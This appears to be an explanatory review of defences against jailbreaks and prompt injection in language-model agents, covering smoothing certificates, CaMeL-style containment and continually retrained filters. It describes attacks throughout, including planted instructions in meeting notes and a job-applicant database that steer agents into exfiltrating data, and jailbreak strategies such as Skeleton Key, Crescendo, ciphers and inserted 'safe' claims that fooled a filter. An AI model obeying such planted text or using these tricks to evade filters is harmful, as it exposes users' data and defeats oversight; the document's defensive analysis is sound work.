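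The main theorem does not cover prompt filters as powerful as the model, or defences that use the model's weights and internal activity. Ball and colleagues see little point in an equally powerful filter, because a developer who could trust it could use it in place of the model. But such a filter still seems useful, because an attacker would have to mislead both the filter and the model with the same prompt. This could be much harder than misleading either one, particularly if their developers trained them differently.

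These proofs also apply to a filter that its operator retrains every week, because on any given day it is still a filter. They therefore give no reason to update a filter rather than leave it fixed. If no filter can be perfect, the operator has more reason to limit the damage when one fails.

### Certificates for language models

Researchers have nevertheless tried to give language models certificates like those for images. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that Gaussian noise can't be added directly to text, because text consists of separate symbols rather than numbers. SmoothLLM, the first defence with a formal certificate against jailbreaks, instead makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, runs the model on every copy and goes with the majority.

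*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the certificate. If α is the probability that one altered copy fails as a jailbreak, the whole attack fails with probability

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 80%, this is 99.4%. With α = 40%, it is only 37%, slightly worse than using a single altered copy. Voting therefore helps only against attacks that small changes usually break.

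The calculation of α in SmoothLLM's certificate is valid only if the text the attacker adds to a harmful request is *k-unstable*, which means that it stops working whenever at least k of its characters change. For randomised smoothing of images, Cohen and colleagues assume only that the attacker's change is small. SmoothLLM's assumption is much riskier because an attacker can look for text that still works after k or more characters change.

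*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the k-unstable assumption rarely holds. In tests with two automated attacks, GCG and PAIR, the attack success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed but did not drop abruptly to zero. The paper proposes a weaker assumption, that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k or more characters have changed, and calculates the new guarantee from attack data. This is more realistic, but the guarantee then depends on future attacks being about as fragile as the ones in the data. Jailbreaks written by people, such as those Pratap and colleagues collected, are probably less fragile.

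*Provable Defense Framework* proposes random ablation, which leaves out random parts of the text while keeping the application's fixed template intact. If the attacker controls only a few words, many of the shortened copies will contain none of them. In a hypothetical case where each copy keeps 10 of 100 words and the attacker controls 3, about 73% of the copies contain none of the attacker's words. But the model then has to work out what the user wants from a tenth of the text. A limit on the number of altered words also makes most sense when an attacker tampers with someone else's text. Someone attempting a jailbreak can write the whole prompt, so there may be no harmless original to protect.

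*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) makes the broadest recent claim, which is that its method defends any language model, even one whose internals are secret, against both established and adaptive jailbreaks. The evidence is the paper's own results, of a kind that Nasr and colleagues often overturned.

The claim doesn't directly contradict the main theorem of Ball and colleagues. That theorem rules out fast filters, while smoothing runs the full model on every copy of the prompt, and changing the prompt can destroy a message hidden in its exact wording. But Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about defences that edit prompts. If a model's developer can mark text with a hidden signature that survives a certain kind of editing, an attacker can hide a harmful request that survives the same editing, again for a specially constructed model. If such signatures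 exist, a guarantee that holds for every language model needs some condition on the attacks, such as SmoothLLM's condition that small changes break them.

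## Can a system be built so that a successful attack does little harm?

Nobody can guarantee that a language model will resist every attack, so its operator also has reason to limit what an attacker gains by misleading it. The basic tools for this are much older than language models. *Permissions* determine which files, accounts and functions a program may use, and a *sandbox* lets a program run without access to the rest of the computer. Ordinary software enforces both, so the wording of a prompt injection does not affect them.

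Coding agents are obvious candidates for a sandbox because they have to run commands to be useful. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, can run each session's commands in a separate container. The security company Sophos points out that users have to switch this on, and that OpenClaw's documentation calls it "not a perfect security boundary". Even a perfect sandbox would protect only what is outside it. If the sandbox contains a company's source code and has an internet connection, an attacker who misleads the agent can still get it to send the code out.

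### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that an agent should not have at the same time:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data outside.

An attacker who wants to steal data through the agent needs all three, so removing any one of them prevents the theft.

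The third ability is easy to grant by accident. An agent that can't send email may still be able to load an image from a web address or show the user a link, and either address can carry stolen data. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers reported this kind of theft between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The makers usually blocked the route the data took, which stopped the theft even if the model still followed an attacker's instructions. But people who connect tools from several suppliers can recombine the three abilities without noticing, and no single supplier can prevent that.

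Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as making a payment. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, usually by having a person approve its actions.

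Meta's example is an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email could direct it to forward the inbox to the spammer. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real inboxes, or require the user to approve any draft to an untrusted recipient. For most users, the last option limits the assistant least. An agent's abilities can also change partway through a session. For example, it could research something on the web, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

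The rule is easy to apply but crude. An agent with only two of the properties can still do damage, for instance by posting spam on a public website. Meta accepts that the rule doesn't deal with spam or with an agent's mistakes. It also expects some of the most popular uses for agents to be hard to fit into the rule, especially background tasks where stopping to ask a person would defeat the purpose.

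### Splitting the agent in two

A finer division keeps all three abilities but gives them to different models. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a *privileged* model that can use tools but never receives untrusted text, and a *quarantined* model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

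Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, which the controller stores as $VAR1. The quarantined model summarises it, and the controller stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then sends a command to display $VAR2. It receives only the names of the two texts, not their contents, so an instruction planted in the email cannot reach it. The controller can safely pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model if the answer is a choice from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check that it is on the list.

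Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. Two years later, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich pointed out another problem. The privileged model chooses the actions, but the quarantined model often supplies their details, and an attacker can make it supply false ones.

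### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes CaMeL, which the same researchers designed to deal with false details as well. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the quarterly report and says Bob's address is in the notes from Monday's meeting. Several people can edit the notes, and one of them is an attacker.

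First, the privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. It sees the request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. Simplified, the program might be:

```
notes   = find_notes("Monday")
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", notes)
report  = get_file("quarterly report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
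```

Next, an interpreter, which is ordinary software written for CaMeL, runs the program one line at a time. When it fetches the notes, it attaches a label that records where they came from and who may read them. These labels are called *capabilities*, and CaMeL is named after them.

The quarantined model then reads the notes and returns an email address. Because the address came from the notes, the interpreter marks it as untrusted too.

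Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy might allow the email only if the recipient is in the user's contacts, or only if the recipient already has permission to read the report. If the recipient fails the check, the interpreter can block the email or ask the user.

Suppose the attacker has added a sentence to the notes telling any AI system to delete the user's files and forward the inbox. The program contains no step that does either. The notes can't add one because, as with a parameterised query, the structure is complete before the untrusted text arrives. The attacker also can't choose a different attachment, because the user's request named the report.

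But the attacker can still persuade the quarantined model to return the wrong address. With no policy, the report goes to the attacker. With the contacts policy, the attacker can only redirect it to another of the user's contacts, who might be a colleague who should not read it. The permission policy prevents this as well, but it also blocks the email to Bob if he is a client who has never had access to the file. If the user had asked the agent to send "whatever Bob wanted", the notes would determine the attachment as well as the address, and the policy would matter much more.

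Untrusted values can also influence which of the program's existing steps run. For example, a program might send the report today if the notes describe it as urgent and otherwise wait until Friday, so an attacker who can alter the notes could choose when it is sent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this *branch steering*. It matters little in a program with few branches, but some agents need very long programs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for agents that operate a computer contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with about 5 and 4 for the office tasks in AgentDojo. A language model's output determined the path taken at 24 of the 40 branches. An attacker who misleads that model still can't add an action, but has far more combinations of existing steps to choose from.

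### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Two attacks were counted as successes in their tests, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains why neither was a clear failure of CaMeL. In one, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark wrongly counted the quotation as obedience. In the other, the user had told the agent to make a payment as a document directed, and CaMeL's designers do not count that as an attack.

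Later tests by other researchers mostly confirmed the security but found a large loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, ran CaMeL on the full AgentDojo benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the competitor. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, used 108 attacks that give the agent no instructions but falsify data it relies on, such as who wrote a message. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) supplemented AgentDojo's test cases with new ones.

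| Test | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Attacks that succeeded: CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed: no defence | Harmless tasks completed: CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | – | 0% | – | 29.9% |
| Choi and colleagues, strictest setting | 49.1% | 0% | 86.5% | 36.5% |
| *The Devil is in the Context*, new cases | 17.5% | 2.5% | – | 27.5% |

The percentages in the last row are consistent with a set of 40 cases, in which 2.5% would be a single attack. On the same cases, attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time against PromptArmor, the filter that deletes planted instructions, while the agent completed 90% of its tasks. PromptArmor's trade-off between security and task completion looks far better than CaMeL's on this test, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues got past PromptArmor about three times in four, mostly with new templates. CaMeL's protection does not depend on an attack's wording,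 an advantage that a test with ready-made attacks does not measure.

Strong models make the benefit of containment even harder to see on such tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks from an extended version of AgentDojo on GPT-5.5, and none succeeded, even without CaMeL. They warn against concluding that the model is immune to adaptive attacks. When every stored attack already fails, CaMeL can't improve the result, so the argument for using it has to rest on its guarantee.

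The loss of usefulness is probably smaller in a careful installation than the table suggests. CaMeL's privileged model must write code to handle each tool's output before receiving any, so it needs the output format in advance, and AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include it. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, added the formats and tested five models on professional tasks in a second benchmark. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. They switched off CaMeL's policies for these tests, so the figures exclude any further reduction the policies would have caused.

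Part of the loss comes from planning in advance. An agent can't write a complete program for "deal with whatever the landlord's latest email asks for", because the steps depend on the email. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested other defences on tasks that change as the agent works. With the best of them, MetaSecAlign, the agent completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but 53.4% on the changing tasks. MetaSecAlign is a trained model that can revise its plans, so a system with a fixed program would presumably do even worse on such tasks.

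*The LLMbda Calculus* reports tests in which one privileged model got around this problem but defeated the purpose of the design. A user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so whoever wrote the file could direct the agent. Attackers succeeded when policy checks were off.

### How containment fails

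In that case the attack succeeded because the program itself gave control to the file, so the attackers didn't need a clever new wording. Other containment failures have similar causes.

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and a coordinator gave the other two their tasks. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague, Julie, and the database contained a planted instruction. CaMeL kept the instruction away from the privileged models of the first agent and the coordinator. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats every request from the coordinator as its user's. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore treated the planted instruction as part of the request. It wrote a program that sent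 Julie the summary and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, on mild assumptions about what users may ask for, separate copies of CaMeL can't guarantee the safety of any such system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data. Their repaired version gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate copies and 0.0% with the repaired version. The 0.2% may understate how serious the flaw is, because the benchmark's attacks did not target it and an attacker who knew about it would.

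Choi and colleagues found an ordinary programming error in CaMeL. In the normal setting, the interpreter was supposed to keep the untrusted label on any value that the quarantined model extracted, but it dropped the label, so the policies never applied to those values. As a result, 23.1% of the falsified-data attacks succeeded, only slightly fewer than the 25.0% that succeeded with no policies. In the strictest setting, which also tracks whether untrusted data influenced a value indirectly, none succeeded.

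*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists weaknesses that remain even if the code is correct. CaMeL treats everything the user enters as trusted, including text pasted from elsewhere. It doesn't check whether the final answer is misleading. It can also leak information through *side channels*, where an outsider learns a secret from how the system behaves. For example, if a program contacts a website only when the user's bank balance is above a certain amount, the website's owner can infer something about the balance from the visit alone.

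So developers have to maintain containment when they add a tool or an agent, and fix its bugs as they would in any other software. But once they have fixed a bug like the lost label, attackers can't bring it back by rephrasing their attacks.

### What a proof can cover

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) separates the part of a system that can be proved safe from the part that can only be tested. The system ranks each text by its source. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents, and finally web pages and other tool results. A text can't raise its own rank by claiming to be important, and anything that draws on several sources takes the lowest of their ranks.

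An ordinary program called the monitor takes the task from the highest-ranked source. It allows an action only if the sources that triggered the action rank high enough. Because there are only a few ranks, Shkolnikov could check every combination up to a certain size. In 8,729 configurations, no lower-ranked source could change the task or authorise an action, and a further argument extends the result to combinations of any size. The proof holds for any language model because the model has no part in the decision, but it assumes that every text arrives with the correct rank and that nobody has tampered with the monitor.

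The monitor doesn't control what the answer contains, so Shkolnikov adds a separate defence for that. The language model first rewrites each lower-ranked text as plain statements, leaving out any commands, and then receives the rewritten texts with their ranks attached. With a fairly small model, Gemma 4 26B, this raised the share of injections that the system resisted from 27% to 94%, but lowered the quality score on ordinary tasks from 77% to 73%. When a second model adapted its attacks over up to ten attempts per scenario, the system resisted them all in 26 of 30 scenarios (87%).

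None of the 12 adaptive attempts to trigger an unauthorised action succeeded, but that result alone would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%. The proof is much better evidence on this point than the test. Only the test covers the content of answers, and Shkolnikov designed, attacked and graded the system alone, with small samples and a single model. The proof covers only what triggers an action, and lower-ranked text may still supply the material the action uses. It therefore doesn't appear to solve the problem of Bob's address, for which a developer would still need a policy like CaMeL's.

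### Policies and approvals

CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users must specify and maintain those policies, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds this hard himself. Choi and colleagues also tested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against policies but doesn't separate the agent into two models. The agent completed 81.4% of its tasks, close to the 86.5% it completed with no defence, but 22.2% of the falsified-data attacks succeeded because the policies didn't constrain the details that attackers had changed. Language models can draft policies, but Choi and colleagues know of no practical way to generate detailed ones accurately.

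When a policy doesn't settle a case, the system usually asks the user. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Meta lists users approving actions without checking them among the ways its rule can fail. These are predictions rather than measurements, but they are plausible given how readily people dismiss cookie notices.

Careful users can also make the wrong choice, because they often depend on the agent for information. Choi and colleagues found coding agents that asked permission before accepting a contributor's code, but the request looked safe because a model that had already been fooled wrote the explanation on the screen. In another test, an automated checker referred 14 of 108 attacks to a human reviewer and gave the right reason for only one. An approval screen is more useful if ordinary software fills it in with facts, such as the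 recipient's actual address.

Some developers are moving away from constant approvals. Willison reported in 2026 that Anthropic had made "auto mode", which spares users most permission requests, the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, on three of its paid plans. This avoids approval fatigue but relies more on automatic checks.

Few companies seem to have adopted the stricter designs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* described CaMeL as an academic prototype in May 2025. In July 2026, after testing web and coding agents that included products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Choi and colleagues concluded that current agents do not isolate trusted data from untrusted data. They didn't survey the whole market, and a company could use such a design internally without announcing it. But companies have an obvious commercial reason for reluctance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against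 Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper by 11 researchers from universities and from companies including Google, Microsoft and IBM. The paper's recommended designs gain security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and much of an agent's appeal is that it can do almost anything.

### When the answer is the harm

All these designs limit what can happen after the model produces its output, but in a jailbreak the attacker needs only the output itself, such as an explanation of how to make a poison. CaMeL is particularly unsuited to this case because it trusts the user's request, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

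Containment helps when a jailbroken model can only do damage through another system. If a shop's chatbot promises a customer an absurd refund, the shop loses little as long as the payment system enforces a limit. David C's rule, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it reads, covers such cases well. The rule doesn't stop a model from giving someone a poison recipe, because reading the answer requires no privileges.

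A malware filter has the same difficulty. It outputs only a label, so it has no tools that a developer could take away, and the attacker wants it to label a malicious file "safe". An operator could open every file in a sandbox, even those labelled "safe", and this may well prevent serious damage. But the protection then comes from the sandbox, and the filter is as easy to fool as before. Sandboxing also works only for harms that a sandbox can contain. It can't contain the harm from a spam filter's mistake, which is complete as soon as the message reaches the reader.

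Planted text can also distort an agent's answers, as with the hidden line in the CV. If CaMeL's quarantined model summarises a contract that an attacker has tampered with, the user could sign something harmful even though the agent took no forbidden action. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response as a less serious outcome, and its rule is not meant to prevent it. That is reasonable for an email assistant, but not for an agent whose users rely on it for medical or legal advice.

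Willison adds that a misleading answer can bypass the restrictions on an agent's actions by getting the user to act instead. An agent that can't send data can still display a message that persuades its user to copy private text onto an attacker's website. No permission setting on the agent prevents this, because the user sends the data. The only remaining defences are the user's caution and whatever makes the model less likely to write such a message.

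## How does a defence that keeps updating work, and how much does it gain?

Containment does little when the model's answer is itself harmful. To prevent such answers, a developer has to make the filter or the model harder to fool, and an updating defence repeats that work whenever a new attack appears. This is similar to patching software, except that an update to a learned filter is supposed to stop a whole family of attacks, including versions nobody has sent yet.

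### The update cycle

A full cycle has seven steps:

1. Someone notices a possible new attack, through a user's report, a reward scheme for researchers who find weaknesses, or an automatic monitor.
2. A person or a slow, careful model confirms that the attack worked.
3. A language model writes many variants of it.
4. The developer retrains the filter on the variants, or adds a rule that blocks them.
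5. The developer sets the threshold at which the filter blocks an input.
6. The developer tests the new filter on old attacks, on altered versions of the new attack and on harmless inputs.
7. The developer releases it.

Confirmation happens after the user has received the answer, so it can use methods too slow for the filter, which has to decide in a fraction of a second. A human reviewer, for example, can spend an hour on one suspicious conversation.

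The variants are needed because a single example combines a trick with a particular request. Suppose the first confirmed attack hides a question about stolen bank cards inside a half-finished computer program. A filter that learns from this example alone might start blocking every mention of bank cards, or every program. Training it on the same trick with 50 other forbidden requests, and on many harmless programs, makes it more likely to learn the trick itself.

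The last checks before release catch filters that stop attacks by blocking nearly everything. The retrained web agent detector WARD, for example, stopped every attack page but raised false alarms on many harmless pop-ups, which a test on attacks alone would have missed.

Some systems need only some of the seven steps. Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak filter each week on its own labels, without the confirmation or variant steps, and this was enough for attacks that changed slowly.

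### Rapid Response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave the first full statement of this approach for jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. They had seen people publicly break new defences within hours of release, and proposed that developers instead watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind after seeing a few examples. To measure how well this could work, they built a benchmark from six published jailbreak strategies, each with an altered version to imitate an attacker who modifies a strategy after the developer blocks it.

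| Strategy | How it works | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request until the target complies | Also translates words, misspells sensitive ones and inserts random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program for the model to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to attach a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing | Also tells the model how to begin its answer |
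| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads the conversation towards a forbidden subject over several messages | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request with a simple cipher or as character codes | Uses Morse code |

The attacks targeted the language models GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Llama Guard 2, another language model, filtered the user's prompts to each of them. Many-shot jailbreaking at first failed completely against this filter. It began to work when Peng and colleagues added a claim to each message that the message was safe, because the filter tended to follow instructions in the text it was judging.

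For each strategy, the defence received one or more successful examples. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, then summarised the trick in each example and applied it to other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. Peng and colleagues call this step *proliferation*. They compared five ways of using the results:

- *Guard fine-tuning* trains the filter further on the examples, the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
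- *Regex* has a language model write text patterns, and blocks any prompt that matches one.
- *Embedding* turns each prompt into a list of numbers and trains a simple classifier on the lists.
- *Guard few-shot* shows the filter the five most similar known attacks whenever it judges a prompt.
- *Defence prompt* adds a reminder about the model's principles to the end of the user's prompt.

Guard fine-tuning did best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15 on the altered versions, averaged over the three models. If a hypothetical strategy had worked 48% of the time, these factors would reduce its success rate to 0.2% in the original form and 3.2% in the altered form. If attempts were independent, an attacker using the altered form would then need about 31 tries on average to succeed once,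 instead of about two.

Regex also cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its advantage on the altered versions, as one would expect of a method that matches wording.

Adding the full set of variants to guard fine-tuning cut the average success rate over original and altered attacks from 12% to about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues kept the training set the same size by repeating examples when they had few, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples and not from extra training. The choice of model to write the variants mattered less. Moving from the weakest to the strongest cut the remaining success rate by about 40%, and not every step up in strength helped.

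The variants did not have to be very good. In one case, the language model was supposed to apply the Skeleton Key trick to a request about bombs, but it wrote a prompt asking for a household device that could warn a community of an emergency. Training on many such mistakes could teach a filter to block harmless questions, which is one more reason to test it on harmless inputs.

In this test, Peng and colleagues set the retrained filter's threshold so that the system refused the same share of training prompts as before. Refusals rose only slightly on other harmless prompts from the same collection of real chatbot conversations. The increase was probably small partly because the new filter had trained on that collection, while the original most likely had not. Users of a different service might notice more refusals.

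The simulated attackers were seriously limited, however. Peng and colleagues generated all the test attacks in advance, including the altered versions, so no attacker could send a prompt to the updated filter, see it fail and try something else. None of the attacks was designed around the way the filter learns. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew the method might find weaknesses particular to it, and leave this to further research. The defence had also seen an example of every strategy in the test, so the test did not measure how well it performs against a completely new one.

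The 15-fold reduction therefore probably overstates the gain against a persistent attacker. The guard tested in *Self-Evolving Defense* also looked nearly perfect until the attacker could adapt. The updated filters in *Rapid Response* might do better than that guard, but testing them on attacks written before the update can't show whether they would.

### Noticing an attack without being told

The *Rapid Response* benchmark starts after someone has found and confirmed a successful jailbreak. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate finding jailbreaks too. They had worked with Transurban, a toll road company that had switched its customer service assistant from a menu of fixed questions to a language model. Transurban's engineers wanted a filter that would keep up with new jailbreaks.

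In a small experiment, Yang and colleagues gave a version of the Llama Guard filter 100 harmful prompts in plain English, and it blocked 72%. When they disguised the same prompts, it blocked 50% of those that used a role-play template, 20% of those hidden in computer code, and 12% of those written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits.

Their own filter, AdaptiveGuard, looks for prompts that are unlike its training data. It represents each prompt x by a list of numbers, f(x), and measures how far this list is from the average list for each class of training prompt, safe and unsafe:

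d(x) = √[ (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ) ].

Here μ is the average for the class, and Σ describes how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. A difference counts for more if training prompts rarely differ in that way. If x is far from both averages, the filter treats it as unfamiliar and uses it for further training.

In tests, the method detected 95.5% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were flagged correctly. The filter then needed a median of two training updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, compared with four for Llama Guard. AdaptiveGuard has only 137 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for the larger Llama Guard, so each update takes little compute.

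Distance from the training data shows only that a prompt is new, though, and new prompts are often harmless. If Transurban opened a road in another country, its customers might start writing in a language the filter had never seen, and a system that automatically learned to treat unfamiliar prompts as attacks would block their messages. The 96.8% would also fall in a service where nearly all unfamiliar prompts were harmless, for the same reason that malware detectors look worse when tested on realistic proportions of malware. Yang and colleagues' training also included a set of jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar input, so detection presumably works best on new attacks that stand out in similar ways, and it might miss an attack written in ordinary, polite English.

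It therefore seems sensible to use such an alarm to choose prompts for confirmation, and to retrain only on the confirmed ones. This is somewhat slower than a fully automatic system, but it means training on fewer mislabelled prompts.

### Forgetting

Retraining on a new attack can also weaken the defence against old ones, which researchers call *forgetting*. A network uses the same parameters for everything it has learned, and retraining changes them in whatever way helps against the new attack. If the new training data contain no old attacks, nothing prevents those changes from weakening the earlier defence.

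In their 2025 experiments on continual training, Dai and colleagues used small colour photographs with ten possible labels. They introduced four kinds of attack in turn: changes of limited total size, distortions of the image's shape, slight changes to every value, and shifts in colour. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under the first two attacks when the developer responds to each new attack by training on that attack alone. The penalty in the last two columns is their proposed remedy.

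| Latest attack learned | No penalty: limited total change | No penalty: distortion | Penalty: limited total change | Penalty: distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited total change | 69.7% | 2.1% | 69.8% | 48.2% |
| Distortion | 45.5% | 54.5% | 62.2% | 61.5% |
| Slight change to every value | 70.5% | 11.2% | 69.2% | 47.3% |
| Colour shift | 66.5% | 3.9% | 61.6% | 25.8% |

Without the penalty, learning to resist distortion lowered the model's accuracy against the first attack by 24 percentage points. The next update restored that accuracy, presumably because the two kinds of pixel change are similar, but it removed most of the defence against distortion. By the end, an attacker could use distorted images again and succeed almost as often as before the developer trained on them.

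The penalty rests on a short argument. Let s(x) be the list of raw scores that the classifier gives to the possible labels for an image x. Suppose that one attack turns x into x₁ and another turns it into x₂. If the loss changes by at most K times the distance between two lists of scores, then

difference in loss ≤ K × ‖s(x₁) − s(x₂)‖ ≤ K × ( ‖s(x₁) − s(x)‖ + ‖s(x₂) − s(x)‖ ).

The second step holds because a detour through s(x) can't be shorter than the direct route. So if neither attack can move the scores far from those of the original image, neither can do much more damage than the other, and a model that resists one should largely resist both. Dai and colleagues therefore train the model to minimise

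ordinary loss under attack + λ × average of [ the largest ‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ over all x′ in T(x) ],

where T(x) is the set of altered versions that the current attack allows and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The ordinary loss rewards the model for getting the right label under attack, and the penalty also makes it keep its scores steady.

The argument doesn't guarantee protection against an attack the developer has never seen, because the training reduces only how far the known attack can move the scores. In practice, the penalty still gave some protection against an unseen attack. For a classifier trained only against attacks that limit the total change to an image, the penalty raised accuracy on distorted images from 2.1% to 48.2% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.2% to 89.4%.

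Replaying old attacks during each update also limits forgetting, and a developer can combine it with the penalty. Dai and colleagues tried a form of replay that picks each known attack for training in proportion to how badly the model does against it. They measured accuracy when each image faces whichever attack harms it most. After all four attacks, this was 29.4% with replay alone and 34.9% with replay and the penalty. Their introduction gives this gain for three kinds of attack, but their detailed results show it for all four.

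The penalty did not give the best result in every comparison. A more thorough form of replay, which uses the most harmful known attack on every image, reached 36.0% without any penalty, but its last update took 8.5 hours, compared with 3.4 hours for the lighter replay with the penalty. Total training time for the whole sequence was almost the same, about 27 hours, because the penalty doubled the length of the initial training. The penalty mostly moved work from after the discovery of an attack to before release, which helps a developer who needs to repair a weakness quickly.

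Training a new model from scratch remains a serious alternative to updating. On the same photographs, a new model trained on the most harmful of all four attacks reached 37.4% accuracy, but training took 61 hours. On two other image collections, training from scratch did better than updating. Even the best of these models mislabels more than six in ten images when the attacker can choose among only four known attacks, so the defence is still weak even if updating doesn't make the model forget earlier attacks.

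Filters for language models may suffer less from forgetting. Each update to AdaptiveGuard changes only a small part of its parameters, which tends to preserve what a model has already learned. Its F1 score on familiar prompts stayed within 0.4 percentage points during the updates and ended at a median of 85%, compared with 80% for the best version of Llama Guard. But testing on familiar prompts doesn't measure whether the filter still catches jailbreaks from earlier updates, so the developer has to keep examples of each jailbreak and test those too.

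### When the attacker evolves too

Developers can generate new attacks themselves instead of waiting for real attackers. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops an automated attacker and a filter together. The attacker keeps a growing collection of jailbreak strategies, some taken from public sources and others made by combining older ones. In each round it looks for disguised requests that get past the current filter, and the filter then trains on them. Madry's classifiers similarly learned from attacks regenerated during training, but DARWIN's attacker also acquires new kinds of attack.

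Qi and colleagues trained an existing filter, Qwen3Guard, for 20 rounds of 500 prompts each. Nine in ten of these prompts were harmless, and half of the harmless ones were disguised in the same ways as the attacks, to stop the filter from treating every strange format as an attack. When they left out the disguised harmless prompts, the share of questions about everyday physical tasks that passed the filter fell from 98.8% to 81.5%. It fell to 58.2% when they trained the filter with no harmless prompts at all.

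To measure how much the evolution itself contributed, they trained other versions with the same budget and number of examples. The table gives the average share of harmful inputs each version detected on nine public datasets.

| Training after the original Qwen3Guard | Harmful inputs detected |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7% |
| Fixed set of attacks from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, attacker fixed at 100 strategies | 90.3% |
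| New attacks each round, attacker fixed at 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing attacker that gets no feedback from the current filter | 91.7% |
| Growing attacker with feedback (DARWIN) | 95.0% |

The full method missed 5.0% of harmful inputs, compared with 10.4% after training on a fixed set of good attacks. Training on the fixed set produced roughly half of the improvement over the original filter, and the rest came from generating attacks against the current filter and letting the attacker grow. Qi and colleagues made this comparison only on harmful inputs, so stricter blocking could explain some of the differences. The final filter, at least, passed nearly all ordinary questions and 80.0% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, while the strongest rival passed 59.0% of those requests, so it was not unusually strict.

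The results against the project's own attacker were less reassuring than those on the public collections, which are static. Later attackers often got past earlier filters. For instance, the attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the filter from the stage with 50. Later filters resisted earlier attackers better, so the training did not cause wholesale forgetting. A developer who stopped updating early would have had a filter that worked against the attacks of its time but failed against most later ones.

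Qi and colleagues also tested the filters on families of attack kept out of the whole process. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time against the filter from the 50-strategy stage and 26% of the time against the final one. They succeeded 49% of the time against a filter trained with a fixed attacker of 50 strategies. Training against a varied and growing set of strategies therefore helped against unfamiliar kinds of attack. Since these attacks did not adapt to the filter, a determined attacker would probably succeed more than 26% of the time.

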